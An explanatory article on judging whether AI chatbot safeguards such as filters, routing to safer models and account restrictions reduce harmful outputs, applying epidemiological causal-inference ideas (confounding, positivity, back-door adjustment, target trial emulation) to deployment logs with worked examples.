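# Judging an AI safety measure from deployment logs: confounding, positivity and identification

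## What does it mean to estimate a safeguard's effect from logs?

Companies that run AI chatbots use safety measures, or safeguards, meant to reduce harmful outputs such as weapon instructions or encouragement of self-harm. A safeguard often covers only some users, topics or regions. The company also keeps a deployment log, which is a stored record of requests, outputs, user attributes and system decisions from real use. An analyst can use the log to compare the harmful-output rate with the safeguard on and with it off. This rate is the share of all eligible conversations in which the system gives a harmful output. The difference between the two rates is sometimes the safeguard's effect, but often it is not, and in some cases no analysis of the log can show whether it is. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they judge a drug from patient records instead of an experiment, and the concepts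 for sorting these cases come largely from epidemiology and statistics.

*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the comparison fails. A router, the component that picks which model answers a query, sends the harder queries to a larger model. The larger model can then look worse in the log than the smaller one, purely because it received harder queries. Similarly, a useful safeguard can look harmful if it is applied to the riskier queries.

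### What each kind of safeguard leaves in the log

A filter is a classifier that scores a request or an answer and stops it when the score is too high. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Handle streaming refusals*, describes the trace this leaves. When a classifier intervenes, the response ends with the stop reason "refusal", plus a category and an explanation, and the developer can retry the request on a fallback model. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, a filtered call returns an error or lists "content_filter" as the reason it finished. Microsoft's *Content filtering* page also describes an "annotate only" mode, open to approved customers, which turns off the blocking but still returns the filter's verdict, so an analyst can see which requests the filter would have stopped.

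Other safeguards switch the conversation to a safer model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the routing works message by message and that each switch is temporary (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). One conversation can contain answers from two models, so the log has to record the model for every message.

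A company can also retrain the model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, to improve its responses to people in distress. Logs record this kind of safeguard as a version label and a date. If the new version replaces the old one everywhere at once, every conversation without the safeguard is older than every conversation with it.

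Account restrictions apply to the user. The parental controls that OpenAI announced in September 2025 put age-appropriate behaviour rules on a linked teenager's account by default, and Microsoft may suspend a customer's access after confirmed abuse. The log shows a flag on the account and, after a suspension, no further activity. Regional blocks, which withhold a model or feature from a whole country, also leave no record of the people they turn away.

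These traces mostly show when a safeguard acted, not when it was on. A filter that lets a harmless request through may leave no trace. Below, a conversation counts as guarded if the company assigned the safeguard to it, whether or not the safeguard visibly intervened, and as unguarded otherwise. Determining whether a conversation was guarded usually requires the system's configuration history as well as the messages.

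### The effect as a comparison of two outcomes

A conversation has $A = 1$ if the safeguard is on and $A = 0$ if it is off, and $Y = 1$ if it contains a harmful output. Each conversation has two potential outcomes, $Y^1$ if the safeguard were on and $Y^0$ if it were off. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) sort cases by this pair in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a glossary for epidemiologists. Some conversations would be harmful either way, and some would be harmless either way. The safeguard prevents harm in conversations that would be harmful only with it off. It can also cause harm if the safer model misreads a request that the default model would have handled well.

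Nobody can sort real conversations like this, because the log holds only one outcome from each pair. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, uses the standard name for this obstacle, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Averages are more tractable. The average effect is

$$E[Y^1] - E[Y^0],$$

the harmful-output rate if the company guarded every eligible conversation, minus the rate if it guarded none. A negative number means the safeguard prevents harm on balance.

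This is one possible estimand, meaning the exact quantity to estimate, including the population it refers to. A company considering withdrawing a safeguard needs the effect among the conversations the safeguard now covers, $E[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid A = 1]$. If the company is considering extending the safeguard, it needs the effect among the conversations not yet covered. These effects can differ a lot when the safeguard runs mainly on dangerous requests. None of them is the same quantity as the raw difference in the log, $E[Y \mid A = 1] - E[Y \mid A = 0]$, which compares two different sets of conversations.

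*The Ideal Trial* (Moreno-Betancur, Wijesuriya and Carlin, 2026) divides the work into defining the estimand, identifying it and estimating it. The last two steps are easy to confuse. An estimand is identified if the stated assumptions and the full distribution of the data, as a log of unlimited size would show it, fix the estimand to a single value. If two worlds with different safeguard effects would produce exactly the same log, the effect is not identified. Estimation means approximating an identified quantity from the finite log we have. More data can improve an estimate, but it can't make an unidentified effect identified. Frauen and colleagues illustrate this with an automated judge that favours long answers, in a setting without unbiased human grades. Having the judge grade more answers makes the result more precise, but the result still measures the wrong quantity.

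### Three conditions and a formula

Three conditions together are enough to identify the average effect. Let $Z$ stand for recorded features of a conversation, such as topic, region and a risk score for the first message.

Consistency links potential outcomes to the log. If $A = a$, then $Y = Y^a$, meaning the recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the status the conversation actually had. This fails if "guarded" covers several different things, such as a strict filter threshold in March and a loose one in April. Igelström and colleagues note that the estimate then averages over the versions. They also require non-interference, which means that one conversation's outcome must not depend on another's status. This requirement is violated if a user encounters the safeguard in one chat and gets the harmful answer from an unguarded one.

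Exchangeability means that, among conversations with the same $Z$, being guarded is unrelated to the potential outcomes:

$$Y^a \perp A \mid Z \quad \text{for } a = 0, 1.$$

Within a level of $Z$, we can then use the unguarded conversations to estimate how the guarded ones would have gone without the safeguard. The condition involves outcomes that nobody observed, so we cannot confirm it from the log. We have to justify it using what we know about how the company assigned the safeguard.

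Positivity requires that every kind of conversation in the target population has some chance of each status:

$$P(A = a \mid Z = z) > 0 \quad \text{for } a = 0, 1 \text{ and every } z \text{ with } P(Z = z) > 0.$$

A rule that always guards some kind of conversation violates it, however large the log.

The advantage of randomisation is that it meets most of these conditions by design. A coin toss is unrelated to anything about the conversation, so exchangeability holds even without adjusting for $Z$, and any conversation could be assigned the safeguard or not. An analyst working from a log has to argue for each condition.

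Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, show in three lines how the conditions turn a hypothetical average into something computable. First, split the population into groups by $Z$ and weight each group by its size:

$$E[Y^a] = \sum_z E[Y^a \mid Z = z]\, P(Z = z).$$

This is the law of total expectation, plain arithmetic with no causal assumption in it. Next, look only at the members of each group that actually had status $a$:

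$$= \sum_z E[Y^a \mid A = a, Z = z]\, P(Z = z).$$

Exchangeability licenses the step, since within a group the potential outcome has the same average whatever the status. Positivity has to hold too, or there is nobody with status $a$ to look at. Finally, replace the potential outcome with the recorded one, which consistency allows:

$$= \sum_z E[Y \mid A = a, Z = z]\, P(Z = z).$$

The last line is called the standardisation formula, and everything in it is in the log. We compute the harmful-output rate among guarded conversations in each group, then average these rates, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. We do the same for unguarded conversations and take the difference between the two averages.

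Zivich and colleagues provide a small dataset to try it on, with 246 people in four groups. Of the 145 who took the action under study, 38 had the outcome, a raw rate of 26.2%. Standardising raises the rate to 28.4%. The largest group has the lowest rate (20%) and makes up 52% of those who took the action but only 41% of the whole sample, so the raw figure gives it too much weight.

The other half of the comparison can't be computed, because all 15 members of one group took the action. That group's rate without the action is the number of members who went without it and had the outcome, divided by the number who went without it. Both numbers are zero, so the rate is undefined, and so is any sum that includes it. If the rule itself requires everyone in that group to take the action, the population version of the formula fails for the same group, because the records would look identical whether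 all 15 or none of them would have had the outcome without the action.

### Reading a causal diagram

Whether exchangeability holds depends on the choice of $Z$, and analysts argue for that choice with a causal diagram, or directed acyclic graph (DAG). Each variable is a point, and analysts draw an arrow from one variable to another if they claim a direct effect and omit it if they claim there is none. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Bulbulia advises researchers who disagree about the arrows to present several diagrams and analyse each.

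Take three variables: the riskiness of the request $R$, the safeguard $A$ and harmful output $Y$.

- $R \to A$: the company guards risky requests more often.
- $R \to Y$: risky requests lead to harmful outputs more often.
- $A \to Y$: the safeguard changes the output, which is the effect of interest.

Guarded status and harm are now associated through two paths. One is the safeguard's effect on harm, and the other is $A \leftarrow R \to Y$. The second is called a back-door path because it begins with an arrow into $A$, and it would associate the two even if the safeguard had no effect. $R$ is a confounder, a common cause of being guarded and of harmful output. Comparing only conversations with the same $R$, which statisticians call conditioning on $R$, blocks the back-door path.

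Conditioning on everything in the log can hide a safeguard's effect. If the safeguard works entirely by switching models, the graph needs a fourth variable, $M$, for the model that wrote the answer, and $A \to M \to Y$ replaces the direct arrow. Conditioning on $M$ blocks that chain, so an analyst who compares guarded and unguarded conversations that the same model answered, at equal risk, will find no effect however good the safeguard is.

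A collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it, causes the opposite problem. It blocks the path it sits on unless we condition on it, which opens the path. Suppose staff review a conversation if the safeguard was on or if the output was harmful, so that $A \to C \leftarrow Y$, where $C$ is review. Every reviewed conversation without the safeguard has a harmful output, because staff would not have reviewed it otherwise. Many of the reviewed conversations with the safeguard are harmless. A safeguard that does nothing would therefore look very effective among reviewed conversations.

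Under the back-door rule, a set of variables is a valid adjustment set if it contains nothing that the safeguard affects and blocks every back-door path from $A$ to $Y$. It is far from obvious that real logs contain such a set. Frauen and colleagues list this as an open question for model routing, even though the logs record the prompt.

### Writing down the trial that the log should imitate

Adjusting for the right variables does not fix a badly defined comparison. To guard against this problem, medical researchers use target trial emulation. They write the protocol of the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then state how each part maps onto their records. *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, provides a 21-item checklist for reporting such studies.

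The errors it prevents are common and large. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies, more than 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned timing. They also describe a comparison of women already on hormone therapy with women not on it, which suggested that the therapy lowered the risk of heart disease. A later randomised trial found a higher risk. Women harmed early by the therapy were less likely to be among the current users. When researchers reanalysed the same data by comparing women just starting the therapy with women who were not, they also found a higher risk.

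For a chatbot safeguard that hands worrying messages to a safer model, a protocol could look like this.

| Component | The trial | Its counterpart in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Every conversation that an adult account opens during a fixed four-week window | Account age field and time of first message |
| Two strategies | On: a detector scores each message and passes flagged ones to the safer model. Off: the default model answers everything | Safeguard setting in force when the conversation opened |
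| Assignment | A coin toss for each conversation | The company's own rule, with adjustment for $Z$ in place of the coin |
| Unit | Conversation | Conversation identifier, plus a user identifier that links chats |
| Start of follow-up | Arrival of the first message, before any output | Time of first message |
| End of follow-up | Last message, or 24 hours after the first if that is sooner | The same |
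| Outcome | At least one output that human graders find harmful under a written definition | Classifier label, with human grades for a sample |
| Estimand | $E[Y^1] - E[Y^0]$ over all eligible conversations | Standardisation formula over $Z$ |

The unit of analysis is the least obvious choice. Messages in a conversation are not independent, even though ChatGPT's router works message by message. A user's fifth message depends on the first four answers, so the safeguard has already shaped the later messages it is applied to. The user is a better unit for an account restriction, which covers all of a person's chats, and when people who trigger the safeguard open a new chat. However, analyzing by user leaves fewer units and requires longer follow-up. The conversation is a reasonable compromise for a switch between models, provided the analyst checks for retries across chats.

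The start of follow-up matters just as much. Suppose an analyst labels a conversation guarded only if the safer model stepped in at some point. If a user gets a harmful answer to the first message and leaves, the conversation ends before the seventh message, where the switch might have come. It is counted as unguarded, so the guarded group excludes such early failures by definition. Epidemiologists call the period before the switch immortal time, because a conversation has to last through it to count as guarded. In one chemotherapy example from Hansford and colleagues, a design with this flaw gave a hazard ratio (the relative rate at which the outcome occurs in the treated group) of 0.56, an apparently large benefit. Emulating the trial's design gave 1.12, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 1.28. Fixing each conversation's status at its first message avoids the problem. Eligibility must also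 not depend on anything that happens later, such as a user complaint.

A protocol fixes a study's design, but it can't supply a confounder that the log lacks, as Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues (2025) make explicit in *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data*. Moreno-Betancur and colleagues add that researchers often trim the target trial to fit their records, which can move it away from the ideal trial that would answer the real question. In their example, a study of childhood asthma, the proper outcome would be a clinical diagnosis, but the records hold only parents' reports. The same could happen to the outcome in the chatbot protocol if an analyst redefined harm as "whatever the classifier flags". The log would then fit the trial perfectly, but if the classifier missed more harm in the safer model's answers than in the default model's, the result would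 still make the safeguard look more effective than it is.

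## Why do guarded and unguarded conversations differ, and what must be adjusted for?

Companies apply safeguards to the conversations they consider risky. A detector passes a message to a safer model when it looks dangerous, and a company puts stricter rules on teenagers' accounts because it thinks teenagers face more risk. Guarded conversations would therefore contain more harmful outputs than unguarded ones even if the safeguard did nothing. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for prescribing a drug (the indication), often the severity of the illness, also affects how the patient fares. The scoping review *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases* covers 117 articles, and confounding by indication appears in 38 of them, more than any other kind of confounding.

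Confounding can be strong enough to make a good treatment look harmful. In spring 2020, before trials had shown that corticosteroids help against severe COVID-19, doctors at a New York hospital gave them to some patients. Hoffman, Schenck and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of a Target Trial Emulation Framework vs Cox Regression*, report that 30% of the 423 patients who received the drugs died within 28 days, against 20% of the 2,875 who did not. The drugs looked worse even though this raw comparison was biased in their favour by immortal time, since patients had to survive long enough to receive them. After adjusting for daily measures of illness such as oxygen levels and blood tests, the researchers estimated that 25.7% would die if doctors treated everyone who became severely short of oxygen, and 32.2% if doctors treated nobody. Randomised trials had found a benefit of similar size.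 The adjusted rates assume that no patient leaves follow-up early, so they can't be compared directly with the raw rates, but the apparent effect of the drugs clearly changes from harm to benefit.

Finnish vaccination records show the same problem even in summer, when almost no flu circulates and flu vaccine can have little effect. Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen (2021) found in *Spotlight influenza* that in the summer of 2013, vaccinated people aged 65 and over went to hospital with respiratory infections at 1.40 times the rate of unvaccinated people. The vaccinated people were frailer, and adjusting for age, sex, past vaccination, past nights in hospital and chronic illness brought the ratio down to 1.08.

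The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because health-conscious people are more likely to get vaccinated. Safeguards that families switch on themselves may have the same problem. Parents who set up controls could be the ones whose children were least likely to run into trouble, which would make the controls look more effective than they are.

### A log of 100,000 conversations

Suppose a chatbot company has a safeguard that hands worrying messages to a safer model. The company's deployment log covers 100,000 conversations and records whether the first message is about an everyday topic or a sensitive one, such as self-harm, and whether the account belongs to an adult or a teen. The numbers in this example are invented.

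| Group | Guarded | Harmful | Rate | Unguarded | Harmful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, adult | 6,000 | 12 | 0.2% | 54,000 | 216 | 0.4% |
| Everyday, teen | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% | 5,000 | 20 | 0.4% |
| Sensitive, adult | 16,000 | 640 | 4.0% | 4,000 | 320 | 8.0% |
| Sensitive, teen | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% | 0 | – | – |
| All | 37,000 | 1,162 | 3.14% | 63,000 | 556 | 0.88% |

In every group that has both guarded and unguarded conversations, the harmful-output rate is half as high for the guarded ones. An analyst who looked only at the bottom row, however, would conclude that the safeguard more than triples the rate. This reversal, an instance of Simpson's paradox, comes from the mix of conversations. Sensitive topics make up 70% of guarded conversations but only 6% of unguarded ones, and among unguarded adults, a sensitive conversation is 20 times as likely to produce harmful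 output as an everyday one.

Every sensitive teen conversation was guarded, so we can't compare guarded and unguarded conversations in that group. But leaving the group out does not correct the raw figures. In the other three groups, 662 of 27,000 guarded conversations are harmful (2.45%), still far above 0.88%.

The standardisation formula does fix them. The three groups contain 60,000, 10,000 and 20,000 conversations, guarded and unguarded together. Weighting each group's rates by these sizes gives, with the safeguard on,

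$$\frac{60{,}000 \times 0.2\% + 10{,}000 \times 0.2\% + 20{,}000 \times 4\%}{90{,}000} = \frac{940}{90{,}000} = 1.04\%,$$

and with it off,

$$\frac{60{,}000 \times 0.4\% + 10{,}000 \times 0.4\% + 20{,}000 \times 8\%}{90{,}000} = \frac{1{,}880}{90{,}000} = 2.09\%.$$

So guarding all 90,000 conversations instead of none would prevent about 940 harmful ones, or roughly one in every 96 conversations.

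The safeguard halves harm in each of the three groups, but the absolute reduction depends on the estimand. For the 27,000 conversations the company already guards, the group rates imply 662 harmful ones with the safeguard and 1,324 without it, a reduction of 2.45 percentage points. Extending the safeguard to the 63,000 unguarded conversations would cut harmful ones from 556 to 278, a reduction of 0.44 points.

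### Applying the back-door criterion

These figures are only right if topic and account type are enough to make guarded and unguarded conversations comparable. To argue that they are, the analyst has to commit to a causal diagram. Let $T$ be the topic, $K$ the account type, $U$ the user's intent, $A$ the safeguard and $Y$ harmful output. A plausible diagram has these arrows:

- $T \to A$ and $K \to A$: the company's rule uses topic and account type.
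- $T \to Y$ and $K \to Y$: some topics lead to harm more often, and so may some age groups.
- $U \to T$ and $U \to Y$: intent shapes what people ask about, and a determined user pushes harder for a harmful answer.
- $K \to T$: in the log, half of teenagers' conversations are on sensitive topics, against a quarter of adults'.
- $A \to Y$: the effect of interest.

The log does not record intent ($U$). The diagram has no arrow from $U$ to $A$, which is correct only if intent affects the rule's decision solely through the topic. The company wrote the rule, so it can check this in its own code.

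Applying the back-door criterion then takes two steps. First, the adjustment set must contain nothing that the safeguard affects. Account type meets this condition, and so does topic, provided the company classifies it from the first message before the safeguard acts. Second, the set must block every back-door path, so each of the six paths has to be checked.

| Path | No adjustment | Topic only | Account type only | Both |
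|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A \leftarrow T \to Y$ | open | blocked | open | blocked |
| $A \leftarrow K \to Y$ | open | open | blocked | blocked |
| $A \leftarrow T \leftarrow U \to Y$ | open | blocked | open | blocked |
| $A \leftarrow T \leftarrow K \to Y$ | open | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| $A \leftarrow K \to T \to Y$ | open | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| $A \leftarrow K \to T \leftarrow U \to Y$ | blocked | open | blocked | blocked |

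In the last row, topic is a collider on the path because account type and intent both affect it, so adjusting for topic alone opens a path that was blocked. If teenagers often raise sensitive topics out of curiosity, an adult who raises one is more likely than a teenager to have a serious reason. Account type then helps predict intent among sensitive conversations. Adjusting for account type as well blocks the path again.

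Under this diagram, topic and account type together form a valid adjustment set, so the analyst doesn't need to know anyone's intent. This no longer holds if the detector also reacts to the wording of a message and wording reflects intent. The diagram then needs an arrow $U \to A$, which creates the path $A \leftarrow U \to Y$. That path passes only through $U$, which the log doesn't record.

Analysts rarely know the whole causal diagram. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, treat the back-door criterion as the gold standard but recommend a simpler rule for when knowledge is partial, the modified disjunctive cause criterion. Under this rule, analysts adjust for every variable that precedes the treatment and causes the treatment, the outcome or both, except those that affect the outcome only through the treatment. They also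 adjust for stand-ins for unmeasured common causes of the treatment and the outcome. For the chatbot, a risk score that a classifier gives to the first message might stand in for the user's intent.

This rule keeps variables that affect harm but not the safeguard, such as, perhaps, the language a user writes in. These variables are not confounders, but in a finite log they will differ somewhat between guarded and unguarded conversations by chance. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* (Shiba and Kawahara, 2021) recommends adjusting for them because it makes the estimate more precise.

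Adjusting for more variables doesn't always remove much more confounding. Baum and colleagues tried 655 alternative sets of variables on their Finnish data and ranked them by how close they brought the summer ratios to 1, the value expected if no confounding remained. Only 18 did better than the original five variables, and only slightly. That is encouraging for analysts with a few good measures of risk, but the Finnish registers held years of hospital history for each person, and a company may know much less about a new account.

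### Which variables to leave out

The adjustment set should exclude anything the safeguard affects, including which model wrote the answer. This also rules out the length of the conversation and the user's rating of it, since people may leave early or complain when a safer model takes over.

Some fields that appear to predate the safeguard can reflect its effects. Suppose the log stores a risk score for each account and the company updates it every night. If the analyst uses today's score for a conversation from last month, the score may already reflect what the safeguard did in that conversation. Inoue and colleagues describe the same problem in studies of exercise, where a single measurement of obesity could be a cause of inactivity or a result of it. Storing the score as it stood when the first message arrived addresses this, but may not be enough for an account that has had the safeguard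 for months, because that score already includes the safeguard's earlier effects.

The other kind of variable to leave out is one that affects who is guarded but has no other connection to harm. Rollout groups are the usual example. Suppose the company sorted accounts into ten equal groups by a random number and, for everyday topics, switched the safeguard on only for group 1. That would explain why 6,000 of the 60,000 everyday adult conversations are guarded.

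Adjusting for rollout group would make this comparison impossible. Group 1 has only guarded conversations (6,000), and the other nine groups have only unguarded ones (6,000 each), so positivity would fail in all ten. If the analyst leaves rollout group out of the adjustment set, they can compare 12 harmful conversations in 6,000 guarded ones with 216 in 54,000 unguarded ones.

The analyst can leave rollout group out of the adjustment set. Positivity has to hold within levels of that set, which needs only the variables that block back-door paths. Rollout group isn't on any back-door path, because its only path to $Y$ runs through $A$. Labrecque, Poole and Stang (2025), in *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited*, make this argument about people who cannot receive a treatment, and extend it to people who cannot avoid one. Such people violate positivity only if the analyst has to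 adjust for the reason they cannot receive or avoid the treatment. If that reason is linked to the outcome only through the treatment, the treatment also has the same effect on them as on everyone else, so the estimate for the 60,000 conversations applies to every rollout group.

Statisticians call a variable like rollout group an instrumental variable, or instrument. Adjusting for an instrument as a precaution can make the estimate worse, as a simulation by Labrecque and colleagues shows. In it, the treatment multiplies the risk of the outcome by 1.30, men can never receive the treatment, and a background factor $C$ makes both treatment and outcome more likely. Each simulated study has 10,000 people. The table gives the average estimated risk ratio, where 1.30 is correct.

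| Situation | Sex left out | Sex adjusted for |
|---|---|---|
| Sex also affects the outcome; $C$ adjusted for | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Sex affects only treatment; $C$ adjusted for | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Sex affects only treatment; $C$ left out | 1.45 | 1.67 |

When sex is an instrument and there is no other confounding, adjusting for sex makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. When $C$ is missing, adjusting for sex makes the bias worse. All the men go untreated because of their sex, not because of $C$, so including them dilutes the bias that $C$ causes. Adjusting for sex removes their contribution and leaves only the comparison among women, where $C$ has its full influence.

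The top row of the table shows the opposite and equally serious mistake. Leaving out a variable that affects the outcome moved the estimate from 1.30 to 1.64. Neither including nor excluding a variable is a safe default, so the decision has to depend on how its values were assigned. A rollout group assigned at random is unrelated to anyone's intent. But if the company gave the safeguard first to the customers it trusted least, rollout group would be a confounder and would have to stay in.

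Among guarded sensitive conversations, 5% of the 10,000 with teens and 4% of the 16,000 with adults are harmful, a gap too large to put down to chance. Unless some unrecorded difference explains it, account type affects harm directly and has to stay in the adjustment set, so unguarded adults can't stand in for the missing unguarded teens.

Many studies adjust for confounding through the propensity score, the probability that a conversation with given characteristics is guarded. A company that feeds every input of its own assignment rule into the score can predict guarded status almost perfectly, and might mistake that for a sign of quality. Shiba and Kawahara warn against judging the score by its predictive accuracy, since its purpose is to balance the confounders. Perfect prediction would mean that comparable conversations always had the same status.

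Finally, a variable can precede the safeguard and still do damage. Suppose the log records whether a user has ever complained about blocked answers. Accounts in group 1 had more blocks to complain about, and users with harmful intent may be more likely to complain. If complaining affects neither later guarding nor later harm, the complaint field is a collider on the path

$$A \leftarrow \text{rollout group} \to \text{complaint} \leftarrow U \to Y.$$

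Adjusting for complaints opens the path between the safeguard and the harm. Among users who never complained, the guarded ones put up with blocks, which suggests that their intent was harmless, while the unguarded ones had little to complain about. The safeguard would therefore look better than it is. Bulbulia calls this pattern M-bias, after the shape of the diagram. The disjunctive cause criterion avoids it here because a complaint causes neither the safeguard nor the harm.

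### When the confounder is in the text

Topic and account type are convenient confounders because each takes only two values. In many systems, the confounder is the content of the request. Causal analysis of deployed learning systems long predates chatbots. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), for instance, examines how Bing places advertisements. A current example is the router described by Frauen and colleagues, which sends harder queries to a larger model.

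This can make the better model look worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the larger model answers 90% of easy queries and 60% of hard ones correctly, and the smaller model answers 80% and 40%. The router sends the larger model 900 hard queries and 100 easy ones, and sends the smaller model 100 hard and 900 easy. The larger model gets 630 of its 1,000 queries right and the smaller one 760. If both answered the same even mix of easy and hard queries, the larger model would score 75% and the smaller 60%.

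The log does not record difficulty, so the analyst has to infer it from the prompt. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, tested ways to do this with 44,241 prompts that 13 models had all answered. They created an artificial log by keeping one model's answer to each prompt, chosen at random with a higher probability for models that had answered well. They then trained new routers on this log and measured the accuracy of the answers each router obtained.

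A router that ignored how the log had selected its answers scored 66.9 out of 100. A simple correction raised this to 83.3. The correction predicts each model's score from a numerical summary of the prompt and compares the predictions, much as standardisation compares rates within a group. A router trained on all 13 answers to every prompt scored 86.0.

So the correction recovered most of what the missing answers would have added. The gain may differ in size for a real router, because the artificial log was built by favouring models that did well on a prompt, not by sending hard prompts to large models. The correction also assumes that the prompt contains whatever determined the choice of model.

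That last condition is much easier to defend when the company's software chooses the model than when users do, because engineers can list the software's inputs. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) give the example of coding assistants, where a project's difficulty or the developer's familiarity with it can affect both which assistant the developer chooses and whether the resulting code works. In their diagram, an unrecorded state of the user has arrows to both the model and the outcome, so adjusting for the prompt leaves a back-door path open.

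## When does a deployment rule leave nothing to compare with?

In the invented log, all 10,000 conversations that teenagers opened on sensitive topics were guarded, so the log has no data on how such conversations go without the safeguard. Whether a bigger log would help depends on why it has no unguarded conversations of this kind. If the company's rule switches the safeguard on for every such conversation, more logging will never produce an unguarded one. This is a structural violation of positivity. If the rule leaves a few unguarded but the log happens to contain none, the violation is practical, and a bigger log may fix it.

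### One empty cell, two explanations

The small dataset from Zivich and colleagues has a cell like this, since all 15 members of one group took the action. They describe two populations the sample could have come from. In one, people in this group cannot go without the action. In the other, each of them has a 1% chance of going without it. All 15 would then take the action 86% of the time ($0.99^{15} \approx 0.86$), so a sample like this would be common, though the paper calls it "unlucky". The sample fits both populations, and we can tell them apart only by knowing how people came to take the action.

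An empty cell in a group of 10,000 conversations is stronger evidence that the rule leaves none unguarded. If each conversation had a 1% chance of going unguarded, we would expect about 100 unguarded ones. But a chance of one in 10,000 would still leave the cell empty about 37% of the time. An AI company is better placed than an epidemiologist to investigate this, because it can read the rule's code and check whether outages or exemptions ever let a conversation through unguarded.

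Suppose an outage let five conversations through unguarded. The standardisation formula would no longer divide by zero, but a single harmful output among the five would move the estimated unguarded rate from 0% to 20%. Across 10,000 conversations, the estimated number of harmful ones would go from zero to 2,000. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) calls such a quantity weakly identified, meaning that the full distribution of the data would fix its value but there are too few observations to estimate it reliably.

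Some cells are best treated as structurally empty despite rare exceptions. Doctors occasionally give penicillin by mistake to patients with a known allergy, so the chance isn't zero. Zivich and colleagues still count this as a structural violation of positivity because their definition requires the chance of each status to be at least some small positive number.

They also point out that the distinction disappears when the records cover the whole target population, as a deployment log easily can. If the question is how many harmful outputs the safeguard prevented last month, the log already contains every relevant conversation. More logging would only add conversations from other months, which help only if they resemble last month's.

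Standard software can still return an estimate when a group has no treated or no untreated cases. *How do causal assumptions work?* (Labrecque, 2026) describes a fictitious prenatal programme that only large referral hospitals use. In those hospitals, 2.3 newborns per 1,000 die with or without the programme. In the other hospitals, 2.9 per 1,000 die without it, and nobody knows how many would die with it. A regression that adjusts for hospital type gives an estimated effect of zero, and a reader could easily conclude that the programme would not work in any hospital.

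The same thing happens with the chatbot log. A linear regression of harm on guarded status, with an indicator for each of the four groups, puts the safeguard's reduction in the harmful-output rate at 1.30 percentage points. The sensitive teen conversations contribute nothing to this estimate. The estimate also differs from the 1.04 points that standardisation gives for the other 90,000 conversations, because the regression gives extra weight to groups with a more even mix of guarded and unguarded conversations.

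### Patients who could only get one treatment

Treatment guidelines often create structural violations of positivity. Churilov, Hayward and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, discuss two stroke treatments: thrombolysis, which dissolves the clot with drugs, and thrombectomy, which removes it mechanically. Patients who arrive more than 24 hours after the stroke generally don't get thrombolysis, and patients without a blocked large vessel generally don't get thrombectomy. A regression can compare the two treatments at equal time since the stroke, but beyond 24 hours there are no thrombolysis patients to compare with, so it has to extrapolate, which Churilov and colleagues call "extrapolating into emptiness".

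*Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* (2022) gives some idea of how much this can matter. Lefort, Sharmin and colleagues combined three patient registries to compare two multiple sclerosis drugs, natalizumab and fingolimod. They varied the analysis, including how they matched patients and how they handled those who stopped taking the drug. Their main analysis covered 5,148 patients who started either drug in 2011 or later, when both were available. They then added everyone who had started earlier, when patients could start natalizumab but not fingolimod, for a total of 7,118.

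Adding these patients changed the results more than any other choice. In the main analysis, matching patients and weighting them mostly led to the same conclusions. In the larger dataset, when the researchers kept patients in the group for their starting drug, matching gave a relapse rate ratio of 1.49 between the drugs and weighting gave 0.92. These results point in opposite directions, and both 95% intervals excluded 1, the value for no difference. Some of the gap may be because matching estimated the effect for patients like those on natalizumab, while weighting estimated it for everyone. Without a randomised trial to compare against, the study shows that the estimates became unstable but not how wrong they were.

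The propensity score in this study did not include when each patient started treatment, so it did not identify the earlier patients as certain to get natalizumab. Leaving out the date would have been harmless if the date affected relapses only through the choice of drug, just as an analyst can leave out a randomly assigned rollout group. The instability suggests that the date also mattered in other ways, perhaps because care had changed, although the researchers did not test this.

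### Which cell does each kind of rule empty?

Companies assign safeguards by account, topic, region, risk score or launch date. The table applies when the feature used for assignment also affects harm in some other way, and so has to be in the adjustment set.

| Rule | Empty cells | Do more logs help? |
|---|---|---|
| Account: on for all teen accounts only | Unguarded teens, guarded adults | No |
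| Topic: on for all self-harm conversations only | Unguarded self-harm conversations, guarded conversations on other topics | No, unless the rule covers only a random share of a topic |
| Region: on in one country only | Unguarded conversations in that country, guarded ones elsewhere | No |
| Risk score: on at 0.8 or above | Unguarded conversations at or above 0.8, guarded ones below | No, although they add conversations close to 0.8 |
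| Launch date: on for everyone from 1 March | Guarded conversations before that date, unguarded ones after | No, because every new conversation is guarded |

If one feature alone determines whether the safeguard is applied, every value of that feature has either no cases with the safeguard or no cases without it. The invented log is a milder example, because the safeguard is certain only for sensitive topics on teen accounts.

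Exceptions to an account rule can supply the missing comparison group without making the comparison fair. If parents can switch the safeguard off, the log will contain some teenagers without it, but their parents chose this, perhaps because they saw little risk. The exceptions would then solve the positivity problem but introduce confounding.

Practical violations are most likely to involve topics, because some topics are rare. Suppose a company guards a random 10% of conversations on every topic. If a topic comes up only 20 times, there is a 12% chance that none of those conversations is guarded. With 100 conversations, that chance falls to about 0.003%, so the company can fix the problem by waiting for more conversations.

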